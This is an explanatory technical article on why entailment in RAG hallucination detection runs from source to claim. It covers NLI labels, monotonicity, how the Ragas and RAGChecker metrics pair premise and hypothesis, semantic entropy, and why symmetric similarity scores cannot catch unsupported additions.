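# Directionality of Entailment in Hallucination Detection for Retrieval-Augmented Generation

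## Why support runs from source to claim

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method of answering questions with a language model. A search component retrieves relevant passages from a collection of documents, and the model uses them to write an answer. This lets the model use material it never saw in training, such as a company's internal manuals or yesterday's news. The retrieved text is the source, and each statement in the answer, usually a sentence or part of one, is a claim.

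Models sometimes add details that are not in the source, or fall back on what they learned in training. A claim that the source does not support is a hallucination. A hallucination detector is any model or prompt that takes a source and a claim and returns a judgement or score of whether the source supports the claim. The result depends on which text is the source and which is the claim. The source "I visited Iowa" supports the claim "I visited the United States", but the reverse does not hold, because someone who visited the United States may have seen only Florida.

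### Support and truth

"Hallucination" has two senses in current writing about AI. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) traces how a term for output not grounded in the input came to cover any fluent statement that is wrong about the world. Some surveys, such as *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), separate factuality hallucination, which concerns world knowledge, from faithfulness hallucination, which concerns the model's instructions, its context and its own earlier text. A RAG detector looks only for faithfulness failures that involve the source.

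The RAG software company Vectara gives an example in the model card of its open detector, HHEM-2.1-Open. The source reads "The capital of France is Berlin" and the claim reads "The capital of France is Paris". The claim is true but is still a hallucination because, as Vectara explains, the model wrote from its pre-trained knowledge instead of the retrieved text. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) classes this as "context inconsistency".

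A claim can also be false and supported. If a source says "The capital of France is Berlin," an answer that repeats it passes the check. It should pass, because the error is in the document collection, and comparing the claim with the source cannot reveal it. This standard suits RAG, which is meant to ground answers in retrieved documents. Suppose a shop has just cut its return period from 30 days to 14, and the model remembers 30 from training. The retrieved page is a better authority than the model's memory, and the operator wants to catch an answer of "30 days."

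### Entailment as a reader judges it

A hallucination detector tests for textual entailment, a relation that researchers were studying before today's language models existed. *The PASCAL Recognising Textual Entailment Challenge* (Dagan, Glickman and Magnini, 2006) describes a public competition in which systems had to decide whether one short text follows from another. It defines textual entailment as a directional relationship between a text T and a hypothesis H, which holds when, "typically, a human reading T would infer that H is most likely true". Researchers now usually call the task natural language inference (NLI) and call T the premise. In a hallucination check, the source is the premise and the claim is the hypothesis, so support is entailment from source to claim.

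The words "most likely" were added to the definition later. PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005) required only that people would typically infer the meaning of H from the meaning of T, although the annotation rules already accepted very probable inferences. The later wording distinguishes textual entailment from logical entailment, which requires H to be true in every possible circumstance in which T is true. In one pair from the data, the text reports a shootout at Guadalajara airport in May 1993 that killed a cardinal, and the hypothesis is that the cardinal died in 1993. Logically, he could have been wounded in 1993 and died of his wounds the next year, but the annotators marked the pair as entailment because no ordinary reader would take the text that way.

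A detector needs this relaxed standard because a strict one would flag many claims that every reader accepts. Strict logic has also proved hard to apply to ordinary prose. MacCartney and Manning report in *An extended model of natural logic* that a system built on first-order logic found a proof for less than 4% of the problems in the first challenge, which they attribute largely to the difficulty of translating natural language into formulas.

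Even relaxed entailment must cover the whole hypothesis. Dagan and colleagues instructed their annotators to answer "no" if the hypothesis contained any part that a reader could not infer from the text. A sentence with one invented date therefore fails, even if the rest of it is faithful to the source.

The rules also let annotators use common background knowledge, such as that a company has a chief executive and that a chief executive is an employee. They excluded highly specific knowledge, such as the price that Yahoo paid for a particular acquisition. Without a further limit, a hallucination detector that followed these rules would accept "Paris is the capital of France" against any source. *7th TEXTUAL ENTAILMENT CHALLENGE @ TAC 2011* (2011), NIST's guidelines for a later round of the competition, sets that limit by requiring that the hypothesis not be entailed by background knowledge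 alone, though text and knowledge together may entail it. A source about the trams of Lyon therefore does not support the claim about Paris, which rests on knowledge alone. The source in the Iowa example does support its claim, because the reader needs background knowledge only to know that Iowa is in the United States and learns from the source that someone went there.

The "most likely" standard still leaves some cases unclear. In the first challenge, two annotators agreed on roughly 80% of the pairs (a kappa of 0.6, which corrects for agreement by chance and counts as moderate). The organisers removed the disputed pairs and another 13% of the original pairs that seemed controversial, about a third of the material in total. Some claims in live answers will resemble the discarded pairs, and there may be no settled answer about whether the source supports them.

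### Three labels

Most NLI data sets use three labels, which *Not another Negation Benchmark* (2022) defines by whether the hypothesis is true, assuming the premise is true. The hypothesis must be true under entailment, must be false under contradiction, and could be either under neutral.

A source that reads "Customers may return unopened goods within 14 days of purchase" entails "A customer can return an unopened item after a week", so that claim is supported. The source contradicts "Customers have 30 days to return unopened goods". It is neutral towards "The shop pays refunds by bank transfer", which may well be accurate but is unverifiable from the source.

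A hallucination detector usually needs only to separate supported claims from the rest, as the early entailment competitions did. The distinction between contradicted and unverifiable claims still matters for understanding direction, because the two behave differently when source and claim are swapped. It also matters to readers, because a careful reader can spot a contradicted claim by its conflict with something in the source, but finding an unverifiable one requires searching the whole source. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* also calls unverifiable content "context fabrication", meaning content beyond the scope of what the prompt or the retrieved knowledge provides.

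### Support as containment

The simplest account of why entailment has a direction treats each text as a set of facts. Adeola (2026), in *Focus On Facts*, writes F(T) for the factual propositions that a text T expresses, and states the condition for entailment as

F(hypothesis) ⊆ F(premise).

The premise must contain everything in the hypothesis, but it can contain more. In Adeola's example, a description of someone in an orange shirt reaching up entails the statement that someone is reaching up, even though the statement omits the shirt. Adeola contrasts entailment with factual parity, F(T₁) = F(T₂), which is symmetric and penalises omissions as well as additions. Parity would be the wrong test for RAG because a one-sentence answer can omit nearly everything in a ten-page source and still be fully supported.

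The Iowa example also appears in Vectara's model card, as an illustration that hallucination detection is "asymmetric". The source "I visited Iowa" supports the claim "I visited the United States" because Iowa is in the United States. If the source is instead "I visited the United States", it does not support "I visited Iowa" because it names no particular state. It does not rule out Iowa either, so the claim is neutral, meaning that it may be true but cannot be verified from the source.

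The example shows that F has to include what a text conveys to an informed reader. "I visited Iowa" doesn't mention the United States, so a check limited to facts the source states explicitly would reject a claim that an informed reader would accept.

Containment can also be defined over situations instead of facts, which reverses the subset relation. MacCartney and Manning treat a proposition as the set of possible situations in which it is true. A premise then entails a hypothesis when the premise's situations are a subset of the hypothesis's. For example, "I visited Iowa" entails "I visited the United States" because the second is true in every situation where the first is true, as well as in others. The two definitions agree because each further fact in a text reduces the set of situations in which the text is true. Anyone who reads both literatures has to keep track of whether the sets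 contain facts or situations.

Both pictures suggest, as a working rule, that a claim can safely drop detail from its source but not add any. According to MacCartney and Manning, most entailment systems of their time followed a similar rule, penalising a hypothesis for adding content but not for leaving it out. The rule works well enough for many sentences but fails for some very common ones.

### Negation and "every"

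Adding "not" to the Iowa example reverses the direction of entailment. "I did not visit the United States" entails "I did not visit Iowa", but the second doesn't entail the first, since someone who skipped Iowa may have spent a month in Texas. The general statement now supports the specific one. The entailing statement is still true in only a subset of the situations where the entailed one is true, because staying out of the whole country is more demanding than staying out of Iowa. It is therefore wrong to assume that the text with the narrower term always carries more information.

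MacCartney and Manning describe such cases by how an expression affects entailment between the terms inside it. Most contexts are upward monotone, which means that entailment runs from the narrower term to the broader one. Crows are birds, so "a crow landed" entails "a bird landed". Negation is downward monotone and reverses the direction. Kissing is a kind of touching, so "didn't touch" entails "didn't kiss". Later systems build in these rules. *Neuro-symbolic Natural Logic with Introspective Revision for Natural Language Inference* (2022), for example, treats the step from "sports" to "table-tennis" as reverse entailment by itself and as forward entailment under a negation.

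Quantifiers add a further complication because they can affect their two arguments differently. "No" reverses the direction of entailment in both, while "every" reverses it in the first and preserves it in the second. MacCartney and Manning's opening example, slightly shortened here, has the premise "Every firm polled saw costs grow more than expected" and the hypothesis "Every big company in the poll reported cost increases". The hypothesis adds a restriction ("big") in the first argument, where entailment is reversed, and drops one ("more than expected") in the second, where it is preserved, so both changes are valid. If "some" replaces "every" in both sentences, the wording overlaps just as much, but the premise no longer entails the hypothesis because the firms whose costs rose may all have been small.

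Two reversals of entailment cancel out. "Nobody can enter without a valid passport" entails "Nobody can enter without a passport" because "nobody" and "without" each reverse the direction. The word "most" blocks the inference both ways in its first position, so a statement about most humans doesn't entail the same statement about most animals, or vice versa. Deleting words from a superlative can also break entailment. In the data of Dagan and colleagues, a text that calls Time Warner the world's largest media and Internet company does not entail that it is the world's largest company, because deleting "media and Internet" makes the claim much stronger.

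These constructions are common in the documents that companies load into RAG systems. Insurance policies, warranties and safety instructions consist largely of exclusions and universal rules. The sentence "The warranty does not cover water damage" supports the answer that it does not cover damage from a burst pipe, but a detector that penalises any new detail would raise a false alarm. If the source is instead "The warranty does not cover damage from burst pipes", the answer "The warranty does not cover water damage" is a hallucination. This error is dangerous because the answer is shorter and vaguer than its source, so it looks like a harmless summary.

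### When the two texts change places

We can work out how swapping the premise and hypothesis affects each label by treating them as sets. MacCartney and Manning list seven possible relations between two expressions, excluding expressions that are always true or never true, and note how the seven group into the three NLI labels. The table gives their word-level examples. For whole texts, x and y are the sets of situations in which the premise and hypothesis, respectively, are true.

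| Relation of x to y | Example | Condition | Label | Label after exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | couch, sofa | x = y | entailment | entailment |
| Forward entailment | crow, bird | x ⊂ y | entailment | neutral |
| Reverse entailment | European, French | x ⊃ y | neutral | entailment |
| Negation | human, nonhuman | no overlap, together exhaustive | contradiction | contradiction |
| Alternation | cat, dog | no overlap, not exhaustive | contradiction | contradiction |
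| Cover | animal, nonhuman | overlap, together exhaustive | neutral | neutral |
| Independence | hungry, hippo | all other cases | neutral | neutral |

Overlap and exhaustiveness do not depend on the order of the two sets, and neither does equality. Only the two strict containments trade places.

Contradiction therefore holds in both directions. *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models* (2019) explains that two texts contradict each other when the events in them cannot coexist, and this does not depend on which text comes first. Human annotators do not always label contradictions this way. In *Correcting Contradictions*, Kalouli, Real and de Paiva examined SICK, a corpus of 9,840 sentence pairs built from picture captions, and found 611 pairs that annotators had labelled as a contradiction in one order and as something else in the other. Most of these pairs had unclear reference.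 For example, "A fearful little boy is on a climbing wall" conflicts with "A fearful little boy is on the ground" only if both sentences describe the same boy, and the annotators had not been told whether they did. Language models are also inconsistent. In *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025), about a tenth of their contradictions did not hold in the reverse order. In RAG, the claim normally concerns the people and things in the source, which removes much of the ambiguity about reference.

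The relaxed standard could make contradiction asymmetric in another way. A reader who learns that Ann bought a lottery ticket would infer that she most likely did not win, but learning that she won would not make it unlikely that she bought a ticket. Kalouli and colleagues follow a definition that avoids this problem by considering both sentences together. Under that definition, two sentences contradict each other if they are "extremely unlikely to be true simultaneously".

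If the premise and hypothesis are swapped, entailment still holds only when the two texts are equivalent, in the loose sense that each makes the other "most likely true". In one pair from the first PASCAL data, "Google files for its long awaited IPO" entails "Google goes public", even though a company can file and then withdraw. Most readers would probably accept the reverse as well. When the premise contains more information than the hypothesis, swapping them changes the label from entailment to neutral. It cannot change the label to contradiction, because whether two texts can both be true doesn't depend on their order.

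The literature is less careful about the neutral label. *What If We Simply Swap the Two Text Fragments* (Wang, Sun and Xing, 2018) proposes testing NLI models by swapping premise and hypothesis. Its formal scheme treats neutrality as symmetric, so that if A has no clear relation to B, then B has none to A. This is wrong in general because, as the table shows, neutral covers three relations, and one of them is reverse entailment. In the paper's own counterexample, "I bought books" is neutral towards "I bought 5 books", but "I bought 5 books" entails "I bought books". Wang and colleagues assume that such pairs are a minority because most of the models they tested lost about as much accuracy on swapped neutral pairs as on swapped contradictions. That evidence is indirect, since it concerns the models' behaviour and not the correct labels. In the original annotations of SICK, 1,513 pairs, about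 15% of the corpus, are labelled as entailment in one direction and neutral in the other. Some of those labels were wrong, but such pairs are not rare.

In RAG, one-way entailment from claim to source is probably even more common among the claims that matter. It occurs when a model adds detail to its source, turning "books" into "5 books" or "the United States" into "Iowa". With the source as premise and the claim as hypothesis, the pair is neutral and the detector should flag it. Swapping the two makes the pair an entailment, so the invented detail passes as supported.

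## Which text is checked against which

An entailment model accepts two texts in either order, so the evaluator must choose which is the premise and which is the hypothesis. RAG evaluation usually involves three texts: the source, the generated answer and, in offline tests, a reference answer, which is a complete and correct answer prepared for the test question. Different pairings measure different things, and only one checks for hallucination.

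Two open-source toolkits, *Ragas* (Es, James and colleagues, 2023) and *RAGChecker* (Ru, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), compute most of the useful pairings. Both split the hypothesis into claims, check each claim against the premise and report the share that the premise entails.

| Premise | Hypothesis | What the result measures | Name in Ragas | Name in RAGChecker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Answer | Support | faithfulness | faithfulness |
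| Answer | Reference answer | Completeness | recall | recall |
| Reference answer | Answer | Agreement with the reference | precision | precision |
| Source | Reference answer | Whether retrieval found enough | context recall | claim recall |
| Each of two answers in turn | The other answer | Equivalence | – | – |

Support is the only one of the first four quantities that a detector can measure on live traffic, because the other three require a reference answer.

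The same distinction appears in metrics that do not use entailment. According to Es and colleagues, the earlier metric BARTScore estimates precision as the probability that a language model generates the answer given the reference, and recall as the probability that it generates the reference given the answer.

### The formulas and a worked example

Ragas computes faithfulness in two steps. A language model receives the question and the answer and turns each sentence of the answer into one or more short statements. It then receives the source and the statements, and gives a yes or no verdict on each with a brief explanation. If S is the set of statements and V the set that the model judges the source to support, the score is

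F = |V| / |S|.

The Ragas documentation page *Faithfulness* gives an example in which the source describes Einstein as German-born and gives his date of birth as 14 March 1879. The answer is that he was born in Germany on 20 March 1879. Ragas splits the answer into two statements, one about the place and one about the date. The source supports only the first, so the score is 1/2.

Es and colleagues tested this score on questions about 50 Wikipedia pages covering recent events. For each question, annotators chose the more faithful of two answers, one ChatGPT wrote with the page and one it wrote without it. The answer the annotators chose also had the higher score in 95% of cases, compared with 72% when ChatGPT rated each answer from 0 to 10. The two answers usually differ a great deal, so the result is weak evidence of how well the score works on answers with a single wrong detail.

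Context recall keeps the source as premise but takes its claims from the reference answer. Ragas' *Context Recall* defines it as

context recall = (reference claims that the source supports) / (all reference claims).

RAGChecker's four metrics fit in one notation. Write A for the claims in the generated answer and G for the claims in the reference answer. Then

- faithfulness = (claims in A that the source entails) / |A|
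- precision = (claims in A that the reference answer entails) / |A|
- recall = (claims in G that the generated answer entails) / |G|
- claim recall = (claims in G that the source entails) / |G|

The denominator always counts claims from the hypothesis, so readers can use it to quickly identify what an unfamiliar metric measures when the name is ambiguous. For example, "recall" alone could refer to the answer or to the retrieved text.

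Suppose a customer asks a shop's chatbot how to return a purchase. The reference answer makes five claims:

1. The shop takes back unopened goods within 14 days.
2. The customer must show the receipt.
3. The refund goes to the card that the customer paid with.
4. The customer pays the postage on returns by mail.
5. The refund arrives within ten days.

The retrieved passages state the first four and add that the returns desk closes at 6 p.m., but they give no time for refunds. The chatbot answers, "You can return unopened goods within 14 days. You must show your receipt. The returns desk closes at 6 p.m."

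| Metric | Count | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | The source supports 3 of the answer's 3 claims | 1.00 |
| Precision | The reference supports 2 of the answer's 3 claims | 0.67 |
| Recall | The answer conveys 2 of the reference's 5 claims | 0.40 |
| Claim recall, or context recall | The source supports 4 of the reference's 5 claims | 0.80 |

Every claim in the answer is supported, but the answer omits most of what the customer needed. Retrieval missed the time for refunds. The model left out the card and postage rules, although the passages contained them. RAGChecker measures this second kind of omission separately with context utilization, the share of the reference claims found in the passages that also appear in the answer. Here it is 2/4.

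Now suppose the chatbot adds, "The shop also offers free gift wrapping," which appears in neither the passages nor the reference. Faithfulness drops to 3/4 and precision to 2/4, but recall stays at 2/5. Recall measures completeness, so it cannot be used to check for hallucinations. An answer with all five reference claims and ten invented ones would have perfect recall.

### Support and completeness in real systems

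The gap in the example is typical. Ru and colleagues evaluated eight RAG systems, combining two retrievers with four language models, on 4,162 questions from ten domains. Average faithfulness ranged from 88% to 96%, and average recall from 44% to 53%. Retrieval explains only part of the low recall, because the passages contained 74% of the reference claims with one retriever and 84% with the other. The references may explain some of the rest. In six of the domains, the researchers used GPT-4 to expand short reference answers into long ones, and a system's short answer can be adequate without every detail in a long reference.

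Their figures also show that a support check reveals little about agreement with the reference. For the system with the best overall score, the reference did not entail 38% of the answer's claims. Most of these, about 32% of all claims, were in the retrieved passages, so a perfect hallucination detector would have passed them. Ru and colleagues count them as incorrect and attribute them to noise in the passages. Some will be real errors, such as a rule for a different product, but harmless extras, such as the closing time of the returns desk, also lower precision.

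RAGChecker defines "hallucination" more narrowly than a source check requires. Its hallucination metric counts only claims that neither the source nor the reference entails. If the reference entails a claim but the source does not, the claim counts as "self-knowledge", meaning that the model got it right without help from the passages. A RAG detector should flag both kinds of claim. The two rates and faithfulness add up to 100%. For GPT-4 with the keyword-based retriever BM25, for example, hallucination is 8.7%, self-knowledge is 3.4% and faithfulness is 87.9%.

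Reading several scores together can locate a fault that a single score would miss. Red Hat's *AutoRAG evaluation metrics* interprets high answer correctness with low faithfulness as a sign that the model is drawing on its training data instead of the retrieved documents. *ragR* (2026), which describes an R implementation of the Ragas metrics, recommends comparing retrieval and answer scores to distinguish retrieval failures from generation failures.

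These diagnoses depend on a judge that uses only the premise. The main example in Ragas' documentation of context recall pairs the retrieved passage "Paris is the capital of France" with the reference "The Eiffel Tower is located in Paris", and shows a score of 1.0. The score should be 0, because the passage does not mention the tower and a reader could accept the reference only from background knowledge, which NIST's rule for the entailment competition excludes. If the output came from a real run, the judging model most likely used background knowledge of the tower's location, and an evaluator who relied on the score would wrongly conclude that retrieval had worked.

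Averaging the two directions can give the same score to an answer that omits a detail and an answer that adds an unsupported one. Ragas' *Factual Correctness* compares an answer with a reference and by default reports F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. In its example, the answer is "The Eiffel Tower is located in Paris" and the reference adds that the tower is 1000 feet high. Precision is 1, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 0.67. If the height were in the answer but not in the reference, precision would be 1/2 and recall would be 1, but F1 would still be 0.67. For detecting hallucination, the metric's precision mode is better than the default, and faithfulness is better still.

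### Entailment both ways

Some methods do need a symmetric relation. Semantic entropy, the best known of them, looks for signs of hallucination without consulting a source. It samples several answers to the same question and checks whether they agree, on the assumption that made-up answers will differ from one another. Differences in wording shouldn't count, so the method has to recognise when two answers mean the same thing.

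Kuhn and colleagues introduced the method in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), and Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed it further. It has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question x. Farquhar and colleagues use ten for single-sentence answers.
2. Put two answers in the same cluster if each entails the other.
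3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each cluster c to get P(c | x), and compute the entropy SE(x) = −Σ P(c | x) log P(c | x).

If the model's token probabilities are unavailable, the share of sampled answers in each cluster can replace P(c | x). With natural logarithms, ten sampled answers give an entropy of 0 if they all have the same meaning, 0.69 if they split evenly between two meanings, and 2.30 if each has a different meaning.

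The clustering step needs entailment in both directions. "It launched on 1 October 1998" and "It launched on 3 May 1998" both entail "It launched in 1998", so a one-way rule could group two contradictory dates through the vaguer answer. The two-way rule avoids this, but it sometimes separates answers that a person would treat as the same. Farquhar and colleagues report such a case for a question about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some sampled answers gave only 1998 and others gave 1 October 1998. The method put these compatible answers in different clusters and wrongly predicted a hallucination.

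The researchers measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer receives a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, where 0.5 is chance. Across 30 combinations of model and task, semantic entropy averaged 0.790 and entropy over the exact wording averaged 0.691, which suggests that grouping answers by meaning is worth the effort.

Two-way entailment is expensive, however, because a model has to compare answers pair by pair. Sankalpana, Vipulanandan and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Graph Kernel Entropy (EGKE)*, showed that a symmetric measure can replace NLI here. They put the question in front of each sampled answer and convert the result into an embedding, a vector that represents its meaning. The similarity between answers i and j is

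w_ij = exp(−‖e_i − e_j‖² / 2σ²),

where e_i and e_j are the embeddings and σ controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. It equals 1 for identical vectors and approaches 0 as they move apart. The distance from i to j is the same as the distance from j to i, so the order of the answers cannot matter.

The rest of the procedure comes from Kernel Language Entropy, an earlier method that takes its similarities from an NLI model. That method treats the answers as points in a network, uses the similarities as connection strengths, and simulates heat spreading through the network for a short time. It then rescales the resulting matrix so that its eigenvalues λ sum to 1. The score is −Σ λ log λ, which is higher when the answers are less similar.

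The new method had the highest average AUROC of any method tested, 0.793, across five question-answering data sets and six language models. Averaging the published figures for semantic entropy gives 0.792, so the two methods are practically tied, but the new one doesn't need an NLI model. The tie depends on a good choice of σ. Sankalpana and colleagues picked 0.1 after comparing seven values across all the data sets and models, and at 0.2 the average falls to about 0.77.

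This success does not carry over to checking an answer against a source, because support has a direction. The source "I visited Iowa" supports the answer "I visited the United States", but the reverse does not hold. A symmetric score gives both orders the same value, so no threshold can accept one and reject the other. Sankalpana and colleagues list the asymmetry of entailment among the drawbacks of NLI because their task is to decide whether two answers agree, which does not depend on their order. Clustering by two-way entailment already discards direction, so a symmetric measure loses nothing essential there. Similarity also fails as a test of support in other ways that depend on how embeddings represent details.

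The method also compares sampled answers only with each other, never with a source. The experiments left out the accompanying passages for four of the five data sets to make the models less certain. The exception was SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems, where the embedding method did worse than semantic entropy with all six models (0.80 against 0.83 on average). That may be due more to the difficulty of telling numbers apart in an embedding than to the presence of context.

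Even the original semantic entropy cannot replace a source check. Farquhar and colleagues limit their claims to "confabulations", wrong answers that vary arbitrarily from sample to sample, and say that the method does not help with consistent errors. If the shop's chatbot learned the old return period in training and answers "30 days" ten times out of ten, the entropy is zero, but all ten answers are hallucinations. Entropy can also be high when every answer is supported by the source. For example, if a customer asks for an example of something returnable, the chatbot may answer "a kettle", "a lamp" and "a radio" in different samples.

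### The user's question

Choosing the direction determines which text is the premise and which is the hypothesis, but not what each should contain. Short answers are often incomplete without the question. "14 days" is not a claim a source could support, and what "Yes" claims depends on what was asked. In their work on semantic entropy, Farquhar and colleagues point out that "Paris" does not entail "The capital of France is Paris" unless the reader knows the question was about France's capital, so they include the question with both answers when testing entailment.

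A question can also change the label for two complete sentences, because it determines which aspect of them the judge compares. *Benchmarking Query-Conditioned Natural Language Inference* (Canby, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the premise "Jack is working in the park" and the hypothesis "Jack is sleeping in the park". An ordinary NLI data set would label this pair a contradiction. For the question "Where is Jack?", the label becomes entailment because both sentences place him in the park.

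Canby and colleagues converted several data sets to this format and tested five GPT and Gemini models with and without the question. They used balanced accuracy, the mean of the accuracies on the two labels, so guessing scores about 0.5. With a few examples in the prompt, the models averaged 0.80 on FActScore, a set of machine-written biographies, when given the question and 0.59 without it. Each pair of biographies comes with 28 questions on average, often with different correct labels, so a judge that cannot see the question has little basis for choosing a label. On RAGTruth, a collection of RAG answers, the average fell only from 0.73 to 0.68 without the question. Canby and colleagues explain that a RAG answer already addresses the question, so including the question helps less.

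Query conditioning has a serious drawback for hallucination detection, because it can miss unsupported claims that aren't relevant to the question. Suppose the source states that Jack is working in the park, and a RAG system asked where he is replies that he is sleeping in the park. A judge that considers only the location will pass the answer, even though the system invented the sleeping. The converted RAGTruth labels are lenient in the same way, since they depend only on the parts of an answer that are relevant to the question. An operator who wants to catch every unsupported claim should use the question to interpret the answer, and then check every claim in the answer.

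The answer can be rewritten as complete statements before the check. If a customer asks, "Can I return an opened kettle?" and the chatbot answers, "Yes", the claim becomes "A customer can return an opened kettle", which the detector can compare with the source. Ragas allows such rewriting because its first prompt includes the question as well as the answer.

Adding the question to the premise is riskier. "Why did the shop cut its return period to seven days?" presupposes that it did. If that assumption is false, an answer that repeats it may still look supported because the premise contains those words. Yet some questions contain facts that the answer legitimately uses. A customer may write, "I bought this lamp three weeks ago. Can I still return it?" and get the reply, "No, because you bought it three weeks ago." The source has no record of the purchase, so a literal check would flag the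 date. Rewriting the claim as a conditional solves this: "If a customer bought a lamp three weeks ago, the customer cannot return it." The source can support that sentence without using the user's message as evidence.

### Pronouns and missing context

Splitting an answer into claims can separate pronouns from the nouns they refer to. Suppose the source reads, "Ann founded the company. Ruth sold it in 2010", and the answer is, "Ann founded the company. She sold it in 2010." In the answer, "she" means Ann, so the second sentence is false according to the source. If a detector receives only "She sold it in 2010", it may take "she" to mean Ruth and pass the claim. Replacing the pronouns first gives "Ann sold the company in 2010", which makes the error detectable.

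When the rewriting step replaces a pronoun in a claim with a name, the name must come from the question and answer, since they determine whom the writer of the answer meant. If this step consults the source, it may choose a name because it makes the claim true, and so correct the error that the detector is meant to find.

Names and descriptions can cause similar trouble. Canby and colleagues give an example in which, in the premise, a class's only girl wins both a track meet and a spelling bee, and the hypothesis is "Charlotte, the only girl in the class, won the track meet". One method they tested extracts an answer to the question "Who won the track meet?" from each text and compares only the two answers. It may extract "The only girl in the class" from the premise and "Charlotte" from the hypothesis, and nothing in those phrases shows that they refer to the same person. On RAGTruth, this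 method averaged 0.59, against 0.73 for giving the judge both full texts and the question. Even with the full texts, a strict check of support would not accept the name unless another passage in the source identified the girl as Charlotte, because this premise does not.

The premise can lack context too. Search systems usually split documents into passages of fixed length, so a passage may begin "It does not cover water damage" without naming the warranty. Adding the title or the preceding sentence from the same document restores the reference.

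The premise should otherwise contain all the passages that the generating model received, and no others. Leaving some out produces false alarms, while adding passages that the model never saw can make a lucky guess look grounded. The amount of text also matters. When Ru and colleagues increased the number of retrieved passages from 5 to 20, faithfulness rose from 88.1% to 92.2%. They attribute the rise to the richer context, but a longer premise is also more likely to entail any given claim, so evaluators should be careful when comparing faithfulness between systems that retrieve different amounts.

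### Reversed arguments in code

To a program, the source and the claim are both just strings of text. A function that expects them in one order will accept them in the other, and will return a perfectly ordinary score:

```python
supports(source, claim)   # does the source entail the claim?
supports(claim, source)   # runs without error, answers another question
```

Mistakes of this kind have reached published data sets and their documentation. In the Hugging Face discussion *Premise and hypothesis wrong way around?*, a staff member noticed that a data set's "premise" column held the shorter texts and its "hypothesis" column the longer ones, and a reply confirmed that the columns were swapped. In *Correct description for label*, plp34 reported that the description of the widely used SNLI data set had the direction of entailment backwards and asked for a correction.

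The most obvious symptom of reversed arguments is that good answers fail. A sentence copied word for word from a long source should get a high score, but the reversed detector tests whether that sentence entails the entire source. Scores then tend to fall as the source gets longer and rise as the answer gets longer, because a longer answer covers more of the source. When the source is only a sentence or two, the detector makes the opposite error and passes answers that add invented details.

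Testing a detector on contradictions will not reveal that its two inputs are swapped, because contradiction holds in both directions. A developer who tries "The shop is open on Sundays" and "The shop is closed on Sundays" will get the expected result in either order. A symmetric score such as F1 also hides the swap. In the Eiffel Tower example from Ragas, swapping the answer and the reference leaves F1 at 0.67, while precision falls from 1 to 0.5.

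Requiring callers to name the arguments prevents many of these errors. In Python, an asterisk at the start of the parameter list does this, and a call that relies on position alone then fails immediately. Two short tests, here for a function that returns true or false, cover the code inside the function:

```python
def supports(*, premise, hypothesis):
    ...

assert supports(premise="I visited Iowa.",
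                hypothesis="I visited the United States.")
assert not supports(premise="I visited the United States.",
                    hypothesis="I visited Iowa.")
```

Both tests should fail if the function passes the texts to its model in the wrong order. They do not detect mislabelled columns in a data set, because the program will pass the wrong text under the right name. A quick comparison of the two columns' average lengths would have revealed the error in the Hugging Face case, since a source is nearly always longer than a claim drawn from it.

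## Why similarity scores miss unsupported additions

Many hallucination detectors measure how similar an answer is to its source instead of testing entailment. The detector converts each text into an embedding and computes the cosine similarity of the two vectors,

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and falls as the angle between them grows. The detector flags an answer whose similarity is below a threshold. This is cheap, since a RAG system has often embedded its passages already in order to search them, and researchers still build on it. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), for example, represents the question, the passages and the answer's sentences as points in an undirected graph, and draws the links by cosine similarity with a threshold of 0.4.

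Cosine similarity, the distance between two vectors, and the proportion of words that two texts share are all symmetric scores, meaning they stay the same when the two inputs are swapped. Entailment has a direction, so a symmetric score alone can't show which text entails the other.

### The limit on symmetric scores

Let s be any symmetric score, and let the detector accept a claim when s(source, claim) ≥ τ. Take a directional pair, in which text A entails text B but B does not entail A. The detector should accept B when A is the source, and flag A when B is the source. Since s(A, B) = s(B, A), there are only two possibilities:

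- The common value is at least τ, and the detector accepts A on the strength of B, which is a missed hallucination.
- The common value is below τ, and the detector flags B although A supports it, which is a false alarm.

The detector therefore makes exactly one error on every directional pair, wherever the threshold is. If a test set contains both orders of each pair, the detector's accuracy is 50%. Neither a better embedding model nor a classifier that sees only the score can change this, because both orders still get the same score and so the same label.

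*AWE* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2018) makes the same point about distances between sentences. In its example, one sentence says that four men in wheelchairs are on a basketball court and two of them are reaching for the ball. This entails a second sentence, that four men are playing basketball. The second doesn't entail the first, but a symmetric distance between them is the same in either direction.

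Their remedy is to give each word one vector for use in premises and another for use in hypotheses, so the score from "crow" to "bird" can differ from the score from "bird" to "crow". In *Sentence Representations via Gaussian Embedding*, Yoda, Tsukagoshi and colleagues (2023) represent a sentence as a probability distribution instead of a point. A distribution has a width as well as a position, so one can lie inside another. They report that their model can estimate which of two sentences entails the other. The limit comes from comparing texts symmetrically, not from using embeddings.

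The proof matters in practice even though a live detector always receives the source first, because a sentence that is the source in one conversation can be the claim in another. Suppose the page for one phone reads "The warranty covers the battery for two years", and the chatbot answers "The warranty covers the battery". The page for another phone reads only "The warranty covers the battery", and the chatbot answers "The warranty covers the battery for two years". The first answer is supported and the second invents the two-year term, but both answers have the same cosine similarity to their sources.

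Exact mirror images like this are probably rare. More often, harmless omissions and harmful additions both lower the score, and the detector applies one threshold to both.

### Omissions and additions on the same scale

Suppose we treat each text as a set of facts, and the source states four. One answer states two of them. Another states all four and adds four claims the source doesn't support. Jaccard similarity, a symmetric score that divides overlap by union, gives both answers 0.5. Faithfulness in Ragas is asymmetric because it measures the share of the answer that the source supports, so the first answer scores 1.0 and the second 0.5.

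| Answer | Overlap ÷ union | Supported share |
|---|---|---|
| a, b | 2/4 = 0.5 | 2/2 = 1.0 |
| a, b, c, d and four inventions | 4/8 = 0.5 | 4/8 = 0.5 |

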